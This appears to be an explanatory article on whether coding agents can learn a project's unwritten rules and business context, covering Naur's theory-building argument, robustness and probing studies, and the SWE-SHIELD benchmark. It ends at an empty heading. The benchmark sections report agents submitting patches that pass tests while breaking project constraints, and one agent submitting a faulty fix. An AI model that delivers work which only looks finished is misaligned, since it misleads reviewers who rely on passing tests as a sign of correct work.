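# Can language models learn a codebase's unwritten rules and business context?

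## What does a codebase leave unsaid, and how does a coding agent read it?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, including program code, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it search and edit files, run commands and read the results. Companies use coding agents on large programs built up over years. A programmer working on such a program must write code that runs, and must also know why the existing code is written as it is, which rules a change must follow, and what the business needs from it. No single file records all of this. Staff learn it over months of work, and researchers disagree about how far a language model can do the same.

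### How a software project keeps its records

Programmers store a project in a repository, which holds its files and the recorded history of changes to them. Each saved change, or commit, carries a short message from its author. The history therefore shows what changed, who changed it and "possibly even why", according to MIT's course notes *Version Control*. But a companion lecture, *Beyond the Code*, observes that many commit messages amount to "fixed blah" or "added foo". The code usually shows what changed anyway, but the reason is lost. The lecture also recommends writing "why not" comments in the code to explain why a programmer deliberately avoided the obvious approach, so that a colleague doesn't later "fix" the code and break things.

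Before a change enters the shared code, someone other than its author usually reads it, a practice called code review. The author submits the change with a description (on the hosting site GitHub, a "pull request"), reviewers comment on the altered lines, the author revises, and a reviewer approves. By its own account, Google asks for three approvals, though one person often gives them all. A fellow engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase decides whether the change belongs there, and a specialist checks it against the conventions of the programming language. Google's engineers apparently put more weight on keeping the code understandable as it grows than on catching errors. The saved comments also let later programmers look up why a pattern was introduced.

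A functional test automatically runs part of a program on chosen inputs and checks that the result is what the task called for. Research on coding agents relies heavily on these tests. In SWE-bench, the benchmark that started much of this work, an agent gets a real problem report from an open-source project and succeeds if its change applies cleanly and the associated tests pass (described in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey of 133 studies by Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). But project rules, the requirements a change must meet to be acceptable in a particular project, often have no test.

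### A refund that must not repeat itself

In a hypothetical online shop's payments program, the refund function sends a request to an outside payment company to return money to a customer's card. If no answer arrives within ten seconds, the function doesn't retry and instead puts the refund on a list for staff to check. Every other function that contacts the payment company retries up to three times, so the missing retry looks like an oversight.

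A missing answer can mean that the request never arrived, or that the money went out and only the confirmation got lost. In the second case, sending the request again pays the customer twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the general remedy. The program gives each operation an identity before sending it and retries under the same identity, so that the outside party can recognise the repeat and return the earlier result. In the invented case, the payment company supports this for charges but not for refunds, which is why the list exists.

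The reasons for this rule could sit in four kinds of place.

1. Scattered knowledge is in writing in the repository, but in pieces. A settings file has the number of refund retries at zero, without explanation. A page in the documentation folder records that the payment company ignores identities on refunds. Neither contains a pointer to the other.
2. Implied knowledge is not in writing as a rule, but the code and its history point to it. The refund function alone bypasses the shared retry code, and a three-year-old commit with the message "fix refund bug" took the retry out.
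3. Outside records are tickets, chats, contracts and other documents beyond the repository. A support ticket describes the weekend on which 340 customers got their money twice. The contract with the payment company makes the shop bear the loss.
4. Unrecorded knowledge exists only in people's heads. The finance manager knows that staff resend stuck refunds by hand every morning, so an automatic retry would collide with them even if the payment company started to recognise repeats.

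The ban on retries is an implicit constraint, a project rule that isn't in the task description and that a newcomer must infer from code, history or discussion. The contract and the morning routine are part of the business context, meaning the facts about customers, contracts, law and company aims that explain what the software must do.

Now someone asks a coding agent to make refunds more reliable, because they sometimes fail when the payment company is slow. The agent wraps the refund function in the shared retry code, as the neighbouring functions do. It adds a test in which a stand-in for the payment company rejects the first request and accepts the second. The new test and all the older ones pass, but no test covers the case that matters here, in which the payment company pays the refund and then sends no answer. In the first slow hour after release, the retries refund customers twice.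 Jarmak opens with a very similar scene: the tests pass, a reviewer looks at a compact change, and the available record may not show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour. A reviewer who remembered the bad weekend would have stopped the change, but one who joined last month might well have approved it.

### Real cases, and a confusion about "tacit" knowledge

Real projects contain the same trap. Meta (2026) describes using agents on a data-processing system of more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Dozens of values in that system must never be deleted, because the program needs them to stay compatible with data in the old format. Yet they are labelled "deprecated", which programmers normally take as a reason to delete them. Two configuration modes also use different field names for the same operation, and mixing them up produces wrong output with no error message.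 Without this information, the agents often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure in detail. An agent had to write a function that sets up a document search engine, and it was given the source of all the code the function depended on. Its version ran without error but failed every test because it broke two unwritten rules. Code elsewhere in the program puts each search query into a fixed template before encoding it, so the stored documents need the same template to match. The function also had to enter its language-model connection in a shared register, because later stages look for it there and silently use a default model if they find nothing. Nothing in the agent's reasoning log suggests that it noticed anything missing. On the benchmark this case comes from, an agent running the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved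 19.1% of tasks unaided and still only about 23% when given all the relevant source code.

Both groups describe "tribal" or "tacit" knowledge as living only in developers' heads, but at least some of it can be recovered from the code. Meta's agents documented more than fifty of these patterns by reading the files, and the most productive question was what knowledge was buried in code comments. Jiang and colleagues had an agent rewrite existing functions and compare the results with the originals. Knowledge that can be recovered in these ways is scattered or implied in the code, even if few people knew it. A more diligent reader could find it without help, whereas no amount of reading would reveal the finance manager's morning routine. *Rasoi* (2026), a paper on visualising the changes that agents make, comes closer to unrecorded knowledge when it describes the few people on a team who carry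 the "big picture": how the modules connect, how the system reached its current form, and how a change in one part will affect another.

The label "business rules" also needs care. Two engineers sorted 75 pieces of knowledge that the *PRAXIS* method had extracted, and business rules were the largest group at 34.7%, followed by habits in using particular interfaces (24.0%), undocumented assumptions about what one piece of code passes to another (22.7%) and conventions for handling errors (14.7%). But most of the projects were AI software, and the business rules were things like how a training program computes its reward and rarely involved contracts or customers.

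A repository's history is its richest source of reasons, at least where people have written them down. *CommitDistill* (2026) observes that commit messages, review discussions, problem reports and design documents hold years of accumulated knowledge, yet developers and AI assistants keep having to rediscover it. *Lore* (2026) proposes a fixed format for commit messages, with separate lines for rejected alternatives and for instructions to whoever modifies the code next. One such line in the old refund commit would have put the implied rule in writing.

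Chen and colleagues sort knowledge by where an automated system obtains it: the codebase, documents, repository history, the results of running the program, and experts. Running the program is a useful addition, because a failed test can expose an agreement that no file spells out. By "experts" they mean human-designed workflows and general rules of thumb for repairing software, rather than someone like the finance manager, and their scheme has no separate entry for a company's contracts or chat threads. The surveyed systems rely mainly on existing code and the use of development tools. Knowledge of design intent, or why a program's work is divided among its parts as it is, has received much less attention.

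### One task from start to finish

Before the shop's agent reads anything, it has only what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. This includes a lot about programming because, as Haldar points out in *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, programmers have documented their whole trade in public, including testing, debugging, code review and the analysis of past failures. A model may therefore have learned that repeating a payment request is dangerous, but it cannot have learned how this payment company treats refunds if that was never public. Meta makes the same distinction between famous open-source projects such as Django, which appear in models' training data, and its own private code, which does not.

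The rest depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and checks. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the harness first assembles a prompt, one long text containing general instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Most harnesses also add the project's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a team keeps in the repository to tell agents how to work there. The entire file goes in at the start, as MIT's *Agentic Coding* notes. The shop's file covers how to run the tests but doesn't mention refunds.

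All this must fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads, and the model's own output counts towards the limit.

The model then either writes a final message or requests a tool call. Here it requests a search for the word "refund". The harness runs the search, appends the results to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Next the model requests the file with the refund function, then a neighbouring function, then the shared retry code, and the harness adds each one to the prompt. The model edits the refund function and runs the tests. They all pass, and the harness adds that result to the prompt too. If any had failed, the model would have revised the code and run the tests again. Finally the model writes a message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

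In this basic form, the loop does not check whether the agent has found the reasons for the old code. The model's output determines when the work ends. The settings file and the documentation page were in the repository, but the agent never opened them, so they did not affect the result. A single command listing past changes to the refund function would have shown the old commit, and agents can run such commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists recent commit history among the things its coding agent can read.

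The support ticket is harder to reach. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose product consists entirely of agent-written code. It treats anything in Google Docs, chat threads or people's heads as non-existent for the agent, so the team moved such knowledge into the repository. As a general claim this is a little too absolute, since a team can also connect its agent to outside systems. MIT gives the example of an agent reading a specification in the note-taking service Notion, and *Why Your AI Coding Assistant Keeps Doing It Wrong* (Hodgson, 2025) describes links to ticket systems and databases. To learn the finance manager's routine, the agent would have to ask a person. It can end its loop with a question, but only if something in its context window gives it a reason to ask.

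### After the session

The edited files remain, and so do any effects on the outside world. Anthropic's Claude Code can restore files it has changed, but it cannot undo actions on remote databases or live systems, such as a double refund. Nothing in the loop changes the model's weights. The conversation stays on disk and the user can reopen it, but a new session starts with a fresh context window.

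An agent can also lose text within a session. When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary (compaction), and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. An engineer who typed "never retry refunds" early in a session may therefore need to repeat it later. In May 2025, Hodgson compared each new session to the first day of a new hire who has read the onboarding material carefully. Some harnesses have since begun to keep notes automatically. Claude Code saves what it has learned to a memory file and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of each session.

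A model's project knowledge can therefore be in three places: its weights, its context window, and external notes such as instruction files, memory files and documentation.

| Place | How knowledge gets in | How long it lasts | The refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Until someone trains the model further | Absent if the shop's code and records were never public; a general caution about repeated payments may be present |
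| Context window | The harness, the user or a tool call adds text | At most for the session, and less if compaction drops it | Present if the agent opens the right files or the user mentions it |
| External notes | A person or an agent writes them | Until someone deletes them, though they can go out of date | Present once someone has written it down, and effective only after loading into the window |

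Notes also take up space in the context window that the task needs. Lopopolo's team first wrote one big instruction file, which crowded out the code and the relevant documents and soon filled up with outdated rules. They cut it to about 100 lines that mostly point to other documents. Meta settled on 59 files of 25 to 35 lines each, and its agents load a file only when the task involves the part of the system it covers.

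## What is the argument that language models cannot understand a project?

A coding agent gets most of its knowledge of a project from text. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important knowledge about a program cannot be written down. He was writing about people, but many critics of coding agents start from his essay.

### The compiler case

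A compiler translates programs from a programming language into instructions that a computer can run. In Naur's main example, group A had written a good compiler for a language L. Group B needed one for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Under a contract, group A gave group B the annotated program text, a good deal of written design discussion, and personal advice.

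Group B sent group A its proposals for adding the new features. In several major cases, the proposals did not use the compiler's existing facilities, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Group B instead wanted to add patches that would have ruined the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Group B got the compiler it wanted, but it needed this advice as well as the documents. Other programmers in the same organisation later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

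The patches might well have passed a functional test. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the correct behaviour, but only some of them fit the program's design.

A second example is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it full time for years and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Other programmers, who ran particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer but kept running into problems that the first group solved easily.

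These are anecdotes, from Naur's own experience or from people he had talked to. The compiler story doesn't quite show that documents cannot hold the knowledge, because the facilities that group B overlooked were in the documentation. The blogger codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, infers that group B had the same information as group A but didn't know which parts of it mattered for the job. On that reading, the knowledge had been written down, but group B failed to use it.

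### What Naur means by a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it for an ability rather than a set of statements. Ryle separated knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. Miller, in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, gives the usual example of a juggler, who could learn every true sentence about the height and angle of the throws and still drop the balls. Ryle also argued that skill cannot consist in following rules. A person can follow a rule well or badly, so if following it well took further rules, those would need rules of their own, and so on without end. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things intelligently and also explain them, answer questions about them and argue about them.

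According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world outside and why it is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see how it resembles what the program already does, and therefore where it belongs. In the refund example, such a programmer would know that the staff's list is there for payments whose outcome is uncertain, and that the missing retry is deliberate. The programmer would also see that a request for "more reliable" refunds is partly a request to find out whether the money has moved.

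Naur argues that documents cannot carry all this because it depends on seeing similarities. Knowing Newton's laws, for example, requires recognising that a pendulum and a planet are both cases of them, as well as knowing the formulas. Nobody can state the criteria for such a judgement, any more than for recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine, so no document can contain them. A program therefore "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. New programmers have to learn the theory by working alongside people who have it, much as one learns to play an instrument. Naur calls rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible".

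The essay almost immediately softens this to a much weaker claim, that such a revival is costly and liable to produce a theory that differs from the original. Those problems would still matter. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Miller quotes, rejected the strong version as unproved and thought that better documentation could communicate everything needed to maintain a program. Miller answers that no presentation of a theory is the theory itself. This is true, just as a book about juggling is not the ability to juggle, but it doesn't follow that nobody can acquire the ability from the book and some practice. Miller also concludes that only a human can have a theory, but gives no separate argument for this.

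### From Naur to language models

On the website Ratfactor, Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, turns all this against language models. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Nobody can work effectively on a large program without a theory of it.
2. People develop theories by doing the work, and cannot get them by reading what the work produced.
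3. Language models take in the products of other people's work and do none of it themselves.
4. So they have no theory of a program, and cannot replace the people who do.

Dave borrows an analogy from Ryle, in which strolling along a finished path is a different activity from the digging and gravel work that made it. A model trained on finished code has been given only the equivalent of the path, and Dave considers its apparent ability to explain a program an illusion. Dave admits that the essay is an argument from authority, and concludes that either models would have to build theories in Ryle's sense or Naur would have to be wrong.

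If Dave is right, a team can still use agents, but the humans must hold the program's theory. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes this consequence but rejects the premise, arguing that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and claims that because agents keep nothing in mind between sessions, the theory must be stored outside their minds, mainly in the code, where people can run and check it. This explains what agents need, but whether the code can supply it is disputed.

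### Where the argument is weak

The claim that a model's understanding is an illusion needs a test that doesn't assume the answer. Naur and Ryle both describe a theory by what its owner can do. If a model could explain a program, justify its parts and place changes well, it would meet that description, and Dave would have to name something else missing. In an online discussion of the essay, *Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and LLMs replacing human programmers*, a commenter called n4r9 objects that one would also have to show why the appearance of understanding is not an illusion in humans. n4r9 also asks whether a theory couldn't, in principle, pass from one mind to another as information. People learn a lot about programs by reading, even if Naur is right that they learn more working beside a colleague.

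Naur's comparison with faces and tunes has also become a weaker argument about machines, because neural networks now learn to recognise faces from examples, even though nobody can write out the criteria. His argument against putting a theory into a rulebook has little bearing on a system that picks up similarities without stated rules.

The third step may have been true of a model that only produces text, but a coding agent edits a program, runs it, reads the error and tries again. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke agrees with Naur about what programmers do and thinks that agents do some of it too. Their logs contain many guesses about how a system works, tests of those guesses, and revisions. Goedecke often races agents to find a bug, sometimes loses, and doesn't believe anyone can debug a million lines of code without building a theory.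 The agents' theories may be local, good enough for a single change as long as too many such changes don't accumulate. They may also come from similar programs in the training data, and Goedecke leaves open how well agents would handle a very unusual codebase.

Goedecke's larger worry is that agents cannot keep the theory they build of a system and must start again every session. The same essay estimates that only about 10% of the agents' output ends up in Goedecke's own code. Most of the rest fails because it doesn't fit Goedecke's mental picture of the system. So Goedecke, who defends agents, still supplies much of the theory in practice.

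One experiment supports the view that agents can learn by doing. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents short exercises in four languages that hardly anyone uses for real work. The agents could run their programs and see the output. GPT-5.4, set to very high reasoning effort, solved 99.7% of the exercises, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest agent solved 11.3%. The same six agents scored within seven points of each other on a mainstream benchmark.

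The best agents found a method that nobody had suggested. Opus first wrote a program directly in Brainfuck, a language of single-character commands, and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, and passed. When the researchers banned such generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck exercises, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

The researchers also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. A written description of the strategy barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck exercises with or without it, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When the researchers added a small library of working helper code, which contained no solved exercises, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved fewer than ten in every case. Naur would have expected the description to fail. The library's success fits *Knowledge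 as Code* better, though the library helped only agents that were already capable enough to use it. The exercises were tasks such as sorting numbers, in languages with public manuals, so none of them involved a company's reasons for doing something.

### A definition that experiments can test

Sceptics often say that language models "only complete patterns". This is trivially true in the sense that they produce likely continuations of text. But to continue the line "this program prints" correctly, a model may need to work out what the program does, so the fact that models are trained to continue text doesn't settle whether they can understand a project.

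*Thinking Machines* (2025) argues more carefully that models behave as if they tracked a program's state, such as the current values of its variables, but do so through statistical regularities in code rather than a real internal simulation. This distinction matters to people using coding agents only when relying on those regularities makes a model behave differently than it would with a real simulation.

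A model can be said to complete patterns to the extent that its output depends on how a program looks (its names, symbols, layout and resemblance to familiar code) rather than on what the program does. Researchers can test this in two ways. A model that relies on what the program does should give the same answers when they change the program's appearance but not its behaviour, and different answers when they change its behaviour but not its appearance.

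### New appearance, same behaviour

Renaming a variable everywhere it occurs is the simplest change of the first type. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) notes that consistent renaming doesn't change what the program does but can change how readable the code is, for people as well as models. Because bad names slow people down too, a small drop in a model's performance would be weak evidence that it doesn't understand the code.

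Early results were mixed. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports that on ReCode, a 2023 benchmark, models generated code less reliably after changes to names, syntax and formatting. Also in 2023, Ahmed and colleagues found that models could still fill in hidden pieces of code after renaming and reordering, which suggests that the models had learned something about meaning.

Newer models differ greatly in how well they handle rewritten code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested whether models could predict what short Python functions would return for a given input. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got 99% right on the original benchmark. After rewrites that kept the behaviour, such as turning one type of loop into another or adding code that never runs, GPT-5.2 fell to 76% and Gemini to 96%. With the variables renamed, GPT-5.2 scored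 76% and Gemini 98%. The researchers also counted the functions for which a model got every tested input right, on the reasonable view that someone who understands a function should not depend on a lucky input. Gemini did this for 97% of the functions and GPT-5.2 for 56%.

GPT-5.2 also fell to 76% on the *original* functions and inputs when a reworded prompt asked the models to pay attention to data types and errors. Its score was between 75% and 80% whether Spiess and colleagues, who used the models' default settings, changed the code, the ordinary inputs or the instructions. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-5.2 was matching patterns and Gemini was not. GPT-5.2's unusual score is the 99%, which may partly reflect memory of a published benchmark in its usual wording, though the experiment cannot confirm that. Still, two language models with the same headline score reacted very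 differently to the changes, so sensitivity to appearance is not a fixed property of language models.

Average accuracy can hide many answers that change from right to wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small open models on hardware designs. Adding redundant brackets made 22% of one model's correct answers wrong and 27% of the other's. Replacing names with neutral ones raised one model's overall accuracy by almost ten points but also made about a fifth of its correct answers wrong.

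These are small puzzles that models solve without tools. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, applied the same idea to whole repositories. They wrote 14 automatic rewrites, used tests to check that the software still behaved the same, and asked agents to fix 54 real problems in both the original and the altered versions. They tested 16 combinations of two harnesses, four models and two benchmarks. In 13 combinations, the agents solved fewer problems after the rewrites, but the drop was statistically significant in only six, and the largest was 6.7 percentage points. Costs rose by as much as 23%.

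One might expect an agent that relied mainly on surface patterns to do worse. But the rewrites targeted only about 7% of the source lines, and the researchers applied them at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones. The failures are perhaps more informative than the average. Some rewrites planted decoys, such as an unused line containing a word from the problem report. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for that word and the decoys misled it. In another, Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, blamed an odd-looking but harmless piece of rewritten code, and submitted its own faulty fix. MiniMax M2.5 noticed in the project's history that the strange code came from the latest commit and undid the change, as a human might have.

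### Same appearance, new meaning

Changing the meaning of familiar symbols is a harder test, and closer to the problem of unwritten project rules. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models a small programming language and its complete formal rules. One version swapped familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction, and the models had to follow the rules in the prompt instead of the operators' usual meanings. Under normal rules, the models predicted a program's final state with up to 90% accuracy. With altered rules or more complicated programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When the models had to write out every step of a long execution, most got none fully right and the best reached 35%.

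Models can make mistakes in long outputs that have nothing to do with understanding. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a much simpler task, which was to predict whether a program runs or stops with an error, and which rule it breaks if it stops. One example program computes a square root but sets a variable to zero just before dividing by it. This would normally be an error, but not if the supplied rules say that "/" means multiplication. Open coding models did especially badly when symbols had swapped or unfamiliar meanings, and still tended to answer as if the symbols had their usual meanings. The experiment didn't cover the strongest commercial models.

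Meta's "deprecated" values, which programmers must not delete, are a real case of the same thing. The missing retry in the refund function also looks familiar but means something unfamiliar. Unlike the models in these two experiments, an agent can run the code and immediately see that "+" subtracts. But running the shop's existing tests would not reveal the double refund.

### Looking inside the network

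A model's behaviour alone cannot show how it reaches an answer, so some researchers examine the numbers it computes while processing a program. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the program from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the numbers contain information about that fact. In 2024, Jin and Rinard used probes on a small model trained on toy programs that move a robot around a grid, and recovered both current and future states of the programs.

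Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, applied the method to real repositories. They recorded 22,714 runs by two open models on 1,231 tasks and trained probes to tell, at any point in a run, whether the current code would pass the tests. The best probe ranked a passing program above a failing one 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, and probes trained on one benchmark still worked on another, though slightly less well. Probes could also predict the results of edits the agent had not yet made, up to about 25 steps ahead, but at that distance they ranked programs correctly only roughly 55% of the time on one benchmark and 65% on the other.

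This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has no information about a program beyond its surface. But the internal numbers also reflect the task and the conversation so far, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. A probe might partly detect that a task is easy, or that the last test run went well. On one of the benchmarks, the signal was still about 0.60 fifty steps ahead, which looks more like a sign of a promising run than of a detailed plan.

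A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) warns that a probe may read something from the network that the network's own later computation cannot. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studied a simple task in which a model must remember which item goes with which name. Probes often found the right answer inside the network when the model gave a wrong one. In one small model, shifting the internal numbers towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while an equally large shift in a random direction corrected 21.

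Interest in this gap came partly from work on code repositories. In a summary of 11,583 repair attempts that Ravulapalli and Chadha cite, failed attempts found 68% of the necessary files but edited only 55%, while successful attempts found 81% and edited 74%. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these failures may be unrelated to the errors in their memory task.

A cruder method is to ask the agent. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) let six models explore artificial codebases of about 30 files, opening or searching a few at a time, and regularly asked them to map how the parts depended on each other. On a scale where 1 is a complete and correct map, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66, compared with 0.58 for a simple script and 0.15 for the weakest model. The models also had to report planted design constraints, such as a ban on one part using another directly.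 Sonnet scored 0.78 on this task and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.74. One model listed parts of the program correctly but later left them out of its map. The results are preliminary because each codebase was run only once, and the scoring gave no credit for a correct link in the wrong format. Still, the ability to state a program's structure and constraints is a good part of what Naur asks of a programmer.

### What the claim predicts about real projects

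If models mostly complete patterns, an agent should be good at finding files that share words with its task and bad at finding relevant files that don't. For example, a search for "refund" would find the refund function but might miss a page that only describes how the payment company identifies requests.

The agent should also be good at inferring rules where a project follows common practice, and bad at it where the only sign of a rule is an exception, such as the refund function's missing retry.

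Writing the rule down would then help less than one would hope, because when a written rule conflicts with a strong habit from training, the model would often follow the habit, as it did when "+" meant subtraction. If Naur is right, even an agent with all the documents in its context window would behave like group B and produce changes that work but ignore the design.

Experiments can settle the disagreement between Naur and Goedecke about retention. If Naur is right that a theory cannot be captured in documents, an agent that starts from notes should do clearly worse than one that still has the original work in its context window, however good the notes are. If Goedecke is right that agents can build theories but lose them, longer sessions or a better memory should close most of the gap.

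## How often does code that passes its tests break the project's rules?

Naur's group B proposed changes that would have worked but didn't fit the compiler's design. The agent in the refund example did much the same, and its code passed every test. Several research teams have counted how often coding agents do this in real projects. Some recovered a project's rules from old code reviews and checked the agents' changes against them. Others showed the changes to maintainers, the people who decide what an open-source project accepts.

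### A fix that Django had already withdrawn

Django, a widely used open-source framework for building websites, once had a bug that produced duplicates when a program fetched records from a database. For example, if a program lists authors with books in print by matching authors to books, an author with three books can appear three times. Django's developers first added a call to `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows. The patch (a proposed change to the code) passed the tests, and they accepted it. They later removed it because it did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the database systems that Django supports.

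The bug then stayed open for almost ten years. When someone submitted a new fix, the reviewers compared three options. One was `distinct()` again, and another was `dict.fromkeys()`, which removes repeats in Python after the database has returned them. They chose the third, `Exists()`, which has the database check whether each author has at least one matching book, so no author can come up twice.

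In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this bug to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent used `distinct()`, a fix that Django had already tried and withdrawn. The fix passed all the SWE-bench tests for the bug, so the benchmark counted the bug as solved.

The bug report didn't include the reasons against `distinct()`. But withdrawing a patch normally leaves a commit in the project's history, so an agent that checked this code's past changes could probably have found a warning. Django's developers had also made the same mistake earlier, and their reviewers accepted it. The case is good evidence that tests miss mistakes, but fairly weak evidence that models lack an understanding that people have.

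### Recovering rules from code reviews

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, to find out how common such cases are. Their tool, DesignHunter, uses a language model to extract each project's unwritten rules, which they call design constraints, from discussions in old code reviews.

1. DesignHunter splits each discussion into groups of six comments. The model extracts the suggestions and the reasons for them, and leaves out procedural requests.
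2. The tool compares the lines that a comment refers to in the contributor's first draft with the same part of the final version. If the draft went against the suggestion and the final version follows it, the suggestion counts as adopted.
3. It groups suggestions about the same problem, including suggestions from different reviews, and the model merges them into a constraint. Each constraint has a description of the problem, one or more acceptable solutions, the conditions under which each solution applies, and example code.

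This produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a random sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of them valid. The researchers then linked constraints to problem reports from two existing benchmarks. Some constraints came from the review of the change that fixed the problem, while others came from elsewhere in the project and resembled that fix. Annotators checked all 2,458 links and kept 1,787, which cover 495 problems in six projects.

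The easier set has 236 problems from Django and the mathematics library SymPy. It draws on SWE-bench Verified, where the human fixes average 13 changed lines. The harder set has 259 problems from four other projects and draws on SWE-bench Pro, where the average is almost 200 lines.

Three language models voted on whether each patch satisfied each constraint linked to its problem, violated it, or did something the constraint didn't cover. A patch counts as satisfying the project's design only if at least one constraint applies and the patch meets every one that does.

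| Agent and model | Set | Passed the tests | Met all applicable constraints | Broke at least one | No constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Easier | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easier | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Easier | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harder | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |
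| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Harder | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Harder | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harder | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |

Between 36% and 43% of each agent's patches broke at least one rule, although pass rates ranged from 13% to 77%. Yu and colleagues emphasise instead that the agents met the constraints on only about 33% to 50% of problems. This is a worse guide to how often agents break rules, because the remaining problems include many where no constraint applied to what the agent had done.

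The measure is also strict, because a problem has 3.6 constraints on average and one violation is enough to fail. On a problem with three constraints, an agent that met each one 80% of the time would still violate at least one in about half its patches.

Whether a patch passed its tests was almost unrelated to whether it met the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was between 0 and 0.12, and none of the values were statistically significant. For six of the seven agents, patches that passed did meet the constraints slightly more often than those that failed, and for Lingxi the gap was 13 percentage points. With around 250 patches per agent, the study could easily have missed a weak association.

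Many of the broken rules concerned error handling, security checks or maintainability. In another Django case, a function tries to lock a file so that no other program can change it. Under the project's rules, the function should catch only `BlockingIOError`, which occurs when another program already holds the lock. The agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much broader category, so real faults such as missing permissions could be handled as if the file were locked.

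On the harder set, the four models broke 377 different constraints in total, but only 35 of these (9.3%) were broken by all four. Yu and colleagues interpret the 35 as project-specific knowledge that current models systematically miss. But for each of the other 342, at least one model didn't break the constraint, though perhaps sometimes only because the constraint didn't apply to the approach its patch used.

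### Telling the agents the rules

Agents still broke many of these rules after being told them, which suggests that not knowing the rules was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the agents the constraints for each problem and asked them to revise their patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 39.9% to 35.3%. No model got below 30%, and all except GPT-5 passed fewer tests than before.

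In one case, the code had to reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions. The agent recognised this constraint but did not make those functions the first choice, so its code still used a new version of the same logic in some situations.

The modest improvement suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. This fits the earlier experiments with redefined symbols, in which models were given the rules and still followed their habits. But some of the constraints may be too vague to act on, and the judges may have flagged some of the remaining violations by mistake.

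### Can language models judge this?

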